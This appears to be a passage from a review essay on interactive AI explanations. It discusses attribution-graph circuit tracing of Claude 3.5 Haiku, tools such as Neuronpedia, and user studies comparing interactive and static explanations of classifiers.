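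Twelve participants said that filtering made the explanations less overwhelming by letting them control how much they saw. Some started with everything and removed detail, while others added it gradually. Eighteen liked the overlays, which participants rated as significantly better than the other three presentations for connecting pixels with meanings. Participants also felt that both tools helped them find the relevant information faster, but Panigrahi and colleagues leave measurements of performance to later experiments.

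Editing was harder to use. Each photo had six menus with two options each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible birds, and a single change could alter several parts of the explanation. Twelve participants found this overwhelming, and 11 had trouble working out which edit had caused what. In 61 of 72 trials, people made one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next. But editing also cleared up misunderstandings. Many people didn't understand why some concepts were crossed out, and six reached a more accurate reading by changing the bird and seeing what happened to the chart. (The crossed-out concepts were those missing from the photo.)

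Twenty participants found editing useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. But all participants rated how well they understood the model, and their ratings did not differ significantly across the four presentations. The explanations were also mock-ups, which let the researchers control what people saw but means the study can't show whether interaction helps people learn how a real classifier works.

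Panigrahi and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Keep input controls independent, perhaps by allowing only one edit at a time.
- Limit the possible edits and results to a number that users can explore completely.
- Choose a default view that is informative enough for people who never touch the controls.

The third seems sensible for almost any interface in this field, since many users won't click. The drawback of the first is that if the classifier relies on a red wing and a red head together, a user who can change only one of them may never find out. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that people might keep editing until the explanation fits what they already believed.

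### How an attribution graph is made

A heatmap shows which parts of the input mattered, but not what the model did with them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing some of the steps between input and output. A team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built the method and its interface for researchers.

A language model has two main kinds of component. Its multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process information at the position of one token, and its attention layers move information between positions. The units in an MLP are called neurons. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so a user who clicked on one would learn little. The method therefore starts by replacing the neurons:

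1. **Replace.** The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the MLPs from features, units that often match a recognisable concept. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.
2. **Match the prompt.** They run one prompt and add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which record how much each position draws on the others. The combined system now gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.
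3. **Compute contributions.** They choose an output word and calculate how much each active feature contributed to it, directly or through other features. The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as the lines between them.
4. **Prune.** A program removes the nodes and lines with little influence on the chosen word.
5. **Browse.** The researcher clicks a node to see text in which the feature is active, the words it makes more likely, and its strongest connections.
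6. **Group.** She selects nodes that play the same role and merges them. In one graph, three features all responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but all that mattered was that it starts with D.
7. **Test.** She suppresses a group in the original model and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The third step is simple arithmetic because the attention patterns stay fixed. If feature s has activation a(s) and its connection to feature t has weight w(s→t), its contribution is:

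C(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The total input to t is the sum of these contributions. Suppose a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the input of a "Texas" feature. If everything else adds 1, the Dallas feature supplies two-thirds of the input.

To decide what to prune, the program ignores the signs of the contributions and turns them into shares that add up to one for each node. It multiplies the shares along a path and adds up all the paths. If "Texas" supplies 30% of the input to the output word "Austin", the path from Dallas through Texas accounts for 2/3 × 0.3 = 20%. With M as the table of all these shares, the influence of every node on every other is:

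B = M + M² + M³ + …

M covers direct connections, M² covers paths with two connections, and so on.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. The default pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers needed an interface for it. Heavier pruning loses more of the explanation. For one prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87 out of 1, while the heaviest left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. The score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

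### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences. It would be hard to tell which from a heatmap, because "Dallas" and "capital" would matter in both cases. Asking the model wouldn't settle it either, because it could write a sensible account of the two steps without having used them.

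In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" both lead to "say Austin". Another path from Dallas to Austin bypasses Texas, so the model seems to have used both paths at once.

The researchers labelled and grouped the features before testing them, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features produced answers that weren't capitals.

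In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the Texas features had merely accompanied a memorised answer. According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found very similar steps in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B.

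*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a medical example from the same research. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and asked which other symptom to ask about. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The graph indicated that the model had reached this suggestion through a possible diagnosis rather than a superficial association between words. After the researchers intervened, its leading suggestion became decreased appetite, a sign of an alternative diagnosis, a biliary disorder. A doctor could use such a graph to learn which diagnosis led to a question, but would still need to judge whether the diagnosis was right.

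### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues, experts using their own tool, estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Other figures measure how well the features imitate the model. Without prompt-specific corrections, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out words that the original predicted with over 80% confidence, which would have been easier to match. For Haiku, the features' normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

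Error nodes are corrections that make the output match the original model's exactly, but they don't explain anything. They have no inputs, so a researcher who clicks back along a path can't go past one. In one example, someone asks for malware in scrambled spelling and Haiku refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what led to the refusal.

Copying the attention patterns also leaves out part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph connects the answer "B" to features for text that follows "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which it did largely through attention. Similarly, if an agent chose a hotel in Coimbra from a list of search results, a graph of this kind might show only that it copied the hotel's name from the list.

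*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later described a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features and add these explanations to the graphs, which could at least partly address the gap.

Attribution graphs also normally show only active features, but a feature's inactivity can determine the output. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, the researchers had to compare the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and examine the features active in at least one of the two prompts.

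The suppression tests are strong evidence for the main steps and weaker evidence for the details. Overall, the graphs predicted fairly well how suppressing one feature would affect another (rank correlation 0.72), but their predictions were much worse for effects many layers later. Researchers usually suppressed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers where this had the largest effect. Part of the agreement between the graphs and the tests comes from the method, because it holds some earlier parts of the model fixed during a test. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento.

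### Public tools in 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making such graphs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain that the tools for finding, displaying and testing circuits had been complex and spread across several libraries, so *circuit-tracer* combines them. It uses the same browsing interface as the original papers, and lets users set a feature to any value and see how the output changes.

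People who don't program can use Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin. Users can type a prompt, generate a graph for it and click through the nodes. They can also search over 50 million features by description, or enter text to see which features it activates most. Each feature has a page with examples, and a steering tool lets users strengthen or weaken features and compare the model's replies.

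The main restriction is the choice of models. Users can browse Anthropic's published graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can't make new ones because this requires access to the model's internals. They can make new graphs for several small open models. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced graphs for Google's Gemma 3 and a version of the library that works with any model in the widely used Transformers format, once someone has written a simple mapping. The model also needs a trained set of replacement features, which can be expensive to produce.

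Since April 2026, Neuronpedia has offered graphs that include attention features (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The method comes from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, and works on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Triangles mark the attention features, and selecting one shows which pairs of other features made the model attend from one position to another.

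Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists newer tools, including a browser for over 36,000 attention heads (the parts of attention layers that determine which parts of the text the model draws on) in 37 models. It also lists the natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity into text. This text is easier to read than a graph, but the user has to trust another model's description.

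None of this lets the user of a commercial travel agent click "Coimbra" and see what led to it. Even for someone with access to the model, each graph explains only one token. An agent writes thousands of tokens during a task, so someone would first have to choose which ones to examine.

### Whether people read the graphs correctly

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs against the model's behaviour but did not test whether other people draw correct conclusions from them. The descriptions of Neuronpedia and circuit-tracer likewise cover what users can do, but not how accurately users interpret what they find. The best available evidence on this question is the researchers' account of their own mistakes.

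To calculate 36 + 59, Haiku works along several paths at once. Some estimate the sum, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The paths then combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the wrong last digit but is still close to the correct sum.

At first, they labelled the features as any user of the interface would, by reading examples of text in which the features were active. They wrongly thought the "6 + 9" feature represented any sum ending in 5. That label would lead a user to expect the feature to matter for 37 + 58, which equals 95. The correct label would lead her to expect it to play no part, because the final digits are 7 and 8.

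The researchers found such mistakes because they could check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Features involved in refusals can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every request a model might refuse. Ameisen and colleagues expect mislabelling to be worse among these features, since there are dozens of them and they differ only slightly.

Reading a graph is also slow. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* quotes an estimate from a Neuronpedia podcast that an experienced person needs about two hours for one prompt. Several projects try to automate this. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a language model writes variations on the original prompt, typically four or five, that keep the sentence structure but change the things it mentions. For example, if a supposed "Texas" feature were also active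 for a prompt about Oakland, the label would probably be too narrow. *ADAG* presents a pipeline that automatically groups the features and describes each group. Automation saves time, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than those from their own automated system.

Suppression provides questions with known answers, so it would be fairly easy to test users objectively. Researchers could show people the Dallas graph, ask what the model will answer without its Texas features, and compare their predictions with the model's actual answer. A second group could see the same information as a fixed diagram. The experiment would show whether clicking through the graph helps people predict the model's answers, and whether people who feel sure of their reading are more often right.

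## Whether interaction itself improves understanding

Interactive displays often show more information than the static displays researchers compare them with, as in the study of clickable solutions to school mathematics problems. Better scores may therefore come from the extra information rather than the interaction.

To test whether interaction itself improves understanding, a study needs to give users the same information in the interactive interface and the comparison interface, but few studies do.

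### A study designed for equal information

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to achieve informational parity with counterfactual explanations, which show the smallest change to an input that would change a model's output. If a bank's model rejects a loan application from someone who earns €30,000 a year, the explanation might be that it would have approved the application had the income been €34,000. As *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) points out, this helps an applicant more than hearing what would happen if she lived in another country, because she may be able to change her income. But asking what would happen if she were male could reveal discrimination.

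Kölmel and colleagues used a classifier that sorted cases into two classes based on five numbers, A to E. Only A, B and C affected the class, though D and E depended on each other. The letters had no meaning, so participants couldn't guess the answer from general knowledge. They had 30 minutes to work out which numbers mattered, using ten cases that the model had put in class 0. They could select a case and click a button to see ten counterfactuals, each a small change that would move the case to class 1. A dash marked every number that stayed the same.

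To find a counterfactual x′ for a case x, the program looks for the lowest value of:

Loss = T + Σ wᵢ × |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / rangeᵢ

T is 0 if the change moves the case to class 1 and 100 if it doesn't. The rest of the formula divides the size of each change by the range of the number being changed, multiplies it by a weight w, and adds up the results. For example, A runs from 0 to 100 and B from 0 to 20. With weights of 1, raising A by 20 adds 0.2 and raising B by 5 adds 0.25, so if either would move the case to class 1, the program chooses to change A. With a weight of 3 on A, raising A by 20 adds 0.6, so the program changes B instead.

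The three groups differed in who chose the weights:

- In the fixed group, all weights stayed equal.
- In the system-randomised group, the program drew new weights at every click, with a 15% chance of barring each number from changing.
- In the user-controlled group, participants set the weights with sliders and could bar numbers themselves.

All 64 participants could generate new counterfactuals as often as they liked. They were students of technical subjects, and most knew little or nothing about methods for explaining AI.

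| | Fixed | System-randomised | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (out of 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand (higher is worse) | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Cases selected plus sets of counterfactuals generated | 63 | 99 | 124 |
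| Time per case | 65 s | 114 s | 52 s |

To test their objective understanding, participants answered questions about which numbers influence the class, how the model would classify new cases, and which change would reverse a decision. The groups did not differ significantly in their scores or their satisfaction. People with sliders explored about twice as much as the fixed group, while those with random settings spent the longest on each case. People with sliders also locked numbers in place more than twice as often as the random settings did. Kölmel and colleagues think they did this to simplify the task.

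The fixed group rated their own understanding highest, and significantly higher than the user-controlled group did, although the two groups scored about the same. The researchers suggest that this reflects an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands something complex. The wording of the rating statement may also have contributed. "I understand how the application's algorithm works" could refer to the program that generates the counterfactuals, and people with sliders had seen more of that program's complexity.

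The sliders themselves may have caused some of the frustration. In one place, the paper describes lower settings as making a number more likely to change, except for the lowest, which stops it from changing at all. Elsewhere, it describes the scale as running the other way. If participants used the first version, their frustration was understandable.

### What the study could have missed

The user-controlled group scored 0.3 points lower than the fixed group. With about 21 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −1.2 to +0.6 points. This makes a large benefit from the sliders unlikely but does not rule out a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations. A study of this size would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about one time in three.

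The groups had similar access to information but saw different amounts of it. The user-controlled group generated many more counterfactuals, and the fixed group never saw what other weights would produce. Comparing the random and user-controlled groups is fairer, because both could see the effects of changing the weights and only how the weights were chosen differed. Their scores were also close. Seeing more counterfactuals should have helped the user-controlled group, so the difference in exposure can't explain why that group did no better.

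The task may also have been too simple for control to matter. Since D and E have no effect on the class, their columns should contain mostly dashes even at fixed settings, and a participant could read much of the answer from the table. A participant who suspected that D and E were irrelevant could test this by using the sliders to stop A, B and C from changing and seeing whether the program still found a counterfactual. But she would have to suspect it first, and the dashes already suggested the answer. Kölmel and colleagues agree that their scenario was simpler than most real ones.

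The study's results concern control over an explanation's settings. No participant pointed at part of an output and asked about it. All three groups could choose a case and click for more, so the study can't show whether people learn more by opening details themselves than by reading a page that already shows everything.

### Cheng's admissions experiment

Kölmel and colleagues report that studies of interactive explanations have had mixed results for understanding, performance, workload and overreliance. They build on a classification from Bertrand and colleagues' 2023 review, which distinguishes selective, mutable and dialogic explanations. Roughly, selective explanations let users choose what to see, mutable ones let them change something and watch the explanation respond, and dialogic ones let them hold a conversation with the system. In a travel plan, expanding a step is selective, forbidding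 the step and having a planner search again is mutable, and typing "why?" is dialogic.

The best result for understanding comes from an interface that lets people change the inputs. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019), 199 people studied an algorithm that rated applicants to a master's programme on four levels, from strong reject to strong accept. Some used an interactive version, where they could change any of an applicant's 15 attributes and see the new decision. Others used a static version, where they could browse a fixed set of applicants. Half the people using each version also saw a bar chart of how the attributes added up to the decision, which made four groups. A fifth group saw only a list of the attributes.

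| Interface | Correct answers (out of 12) | Self-reported understanding (out of 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 min |
| Static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 min |
| Static with bar chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 min |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 min |
| Interactive with bar chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 min |

People with an interactive version answered about 1.6 more questions correctly than those with a static one, and took about 4.3 minutes longer. (The paper reports larger differences, 2.06 questions and 4.75 minutes, apparently because that analysis counts the people who saw only the list as users of a static interface.)

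Most people would guess that better grades help an applicant, so a correct answer about grades is weak evidence that they understand the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of three attributes and asked what effect raising each one would have. Kölmel and colleagues got the idea of using meaningless letters from this.

The gain is about 0.85 standard deviations, judging by the published standard errors. This is well above the 0.4 that the Kölmel study leaves open, so that study's size alone is unlikely to explain the different results. There are several other possible explanations:

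- Cheng's participants could take as long as they wanted, and the interactive groups took longer. Everyone in the Kölmel study had the same 30 minutes.
- Cheng's interactive groups could change one attribute and keep the others the same. Real applicants usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell from browsing them which difference mattered. A static page could provide the same evidence by showing pairs of applicants who differ in only one attribute.
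- Cheng's participants changed the model's input, while Kölmel's changed how a program searched for examples. Trying a different test score is easier to understand than adjusting a weight in a search.
- Cheng and colleagues leave it unclear whether people could still use the interface during the quiz. If they could, those with an interactive version could have looked up some answers by entering the changes in the question.

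*IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) cites this experiment and two other works for the claim that interactivity promotes trust and understanding, but Cheng and colleagues found no effect on trust. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine deciding on admissions however well they understood it. *IXAII* also describes a new interface that lets users switch between four methods of explaining a prediction. The seven people interviewed about it were mostly positive, but there was no comparison interface, so the interviews can't show whether switching improved their understanding.

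### Two studies where people only liked interaction more

*Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 80 people advised a fictional customer about her car insurance quote. Everyone saw cards showing how much each fact about the customer raised or lowered the price. Half could also sort the cards in three ways and open pages showing what she would pay with, for example, a different car.

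The people who could explore were more satisfied (4.53 versus 4.11 out of 6), but they understood no more, averaging 14.7 out of 22 on the test versus 15.1 for the others. They had extra information as well as extra controls, so unequal information can't explain the lack of benefit. The test may partly explain it. The questions covered which facts affected Marianne's price, in which direction, and whether the effects would differ for someone else, and most of this was on the basic cards. None of these question types covered what she would pay with another car, which the additional pages showed.

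In the same experiment, half of the participants received explanatory text, such as an insurance expert's note on why a fact matters. They scored 15.5, compared with 14.3 for the others, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Adding this text may have helped more than adding interactive controls.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, ran a much larger experiment with three tasks and 1,296 people in each. In two tasks, people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release before trial. In the third, people identified someone's profession from a short biography. The static explanations used colour to show which facts or words had influenced the AI's prediction. The interactive ones also let people change a defendant's details or delete words and watch the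 prediction change.

Interactive explanations did not make people's decisions more accurate than static explanations did, and people accepted the AI's wrong predictions about as often with either kind. But in both tasks about defendants, they rated the AI's help as more useful when the explanations were interactive. Those who used interactive explanations took 12 minutes, and the others took 7.

Liu and colleagues' negative result is the strongest because they planned for enough participants to make detecting even small effects likely. However, they measured participants' decisions rather than their understanding. The AI was right about defendants only 66% to 68% of the time on cases like those it had learned from, so a participant could know exactly how it weighed previous arrests and still not know whether a particular defendant would turn up in court.

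### Where interaction could help

The main argument for interaction is that only the user knows what she finds confusing. Someone who believes that an admissions algorithm ignores test scores can change a score and see that she is wrong. A static page may not include that example, because its designer doesn't know what she believes. Nor can the page cover every possible applicant, since 15 attributes with five values each allow about 30 billion combinations.

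Research on education also supports learning by doing. Kölmel and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Evans and Gibbons in which interactive multimedia lessons led to deeper learning than static ones. They also cite a 2025 study by Suffian and colleagues in which people understood a model better when they could give feedback on its counterfactual explanations. Cheng's result is consistent with this, though the extra time and information could account for much of it.

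Kölmel and colleagues expected beginners to have difficulty coming up with questions to test, and Liu's pilot study suggests they were right. Some of its 15 participants hardly touched the controls, while others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." In the main experiment, people with interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their decisions in one task about defendants, and race and sex in the other. They may have been testing beliefs they already held. Liu and colleagues warn that interaction could reinforce biases in this way, although they acknowledge that race was correlated with reoffending in the second data set.

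### What interaction costs

Users also have to learn the controls, which leaves less attention for the model. The clearest evidence of this is the high mental demand and frustration in Kölmel's user-controlled group, and Panigrahi and colleagues saw something similar when people edited pictures of birds. Kölmel's system-randomised group reported the least frustration, so explanations that change need not be unpleasant if users don't have to manage the changes. Some people avoid the effort entirely. Bove and colleagues excluded nine people from their analysis who had answered all the questions without interacting with the interface.

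People may also mistake activity for understanding, though the evidence on this is mixed. In Cheng's experiment, people with interactive versions felt they understood more and actually did understand more. In the Kölmel study, people with sliders felt they understood less, although they scored about the same as the others. But reviewers of agent traces became more confident in the errors they missed when they had a richer interface. *Features of Explainability* (2022) identifies two earlier studies of explanations where objective and subjective measures diverged. Designers therefore can't rely on users' ratings to tell whether an interactive explanation works.

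Kölmel and colleagues recommend giving controls a clear purpose, for example by telling users what they could learn by changing a setting. They also suggest sensible defaults and example questions. These changes could reduce users' effort while keeping some of their freedom, but the team has not tested them.

### What a decisive experiment would compare

To test pointing itself, researchers could have people check an agent's travel plans, half of them faulty. Every step would have the same details behind it, such as prices, timetables and the agent's sources. Four groups would get these details in different ways:

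| Group | How people see the details | What a comparison with the first group would show |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | They click the steps they want to examine | – |
| Replay | They see the details that a partner in the first group opened, in the same order and for the same time | Whether choosing helps when people see identical information |
| Guided | The system opens the steps it considers most important to check | Whether users choose better than the system |
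| All open | Everything is on one static page | Whether clicking is better than simply reading |

The replay group is the most important addition. Equal access was not enough in the Kölmel study because people used it so differently. In this experiment, partners would see exactly the same things, so if those who chose for themselves still understood more, the difference would have to come from choosing. To find out why choosing helped, researchers could ask the choosers to state a question before each click and show these questions to half of the replay group. If that half then understood as much as the choosers, the benefit probably came from knowing what to look for. Otherwise, it could come from the act of choosing or from pursuing one's own questions.

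All groups would need to practice with the controls first and then have the same amount of time. The researchers would count missed errors and false alarms separately. They would also close the interface and ask people to predict what the agent would do in new situations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, the study would need about 64 people per group, which is how many Kölmel and colleagues had in total. For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, it would need about 175 per group.
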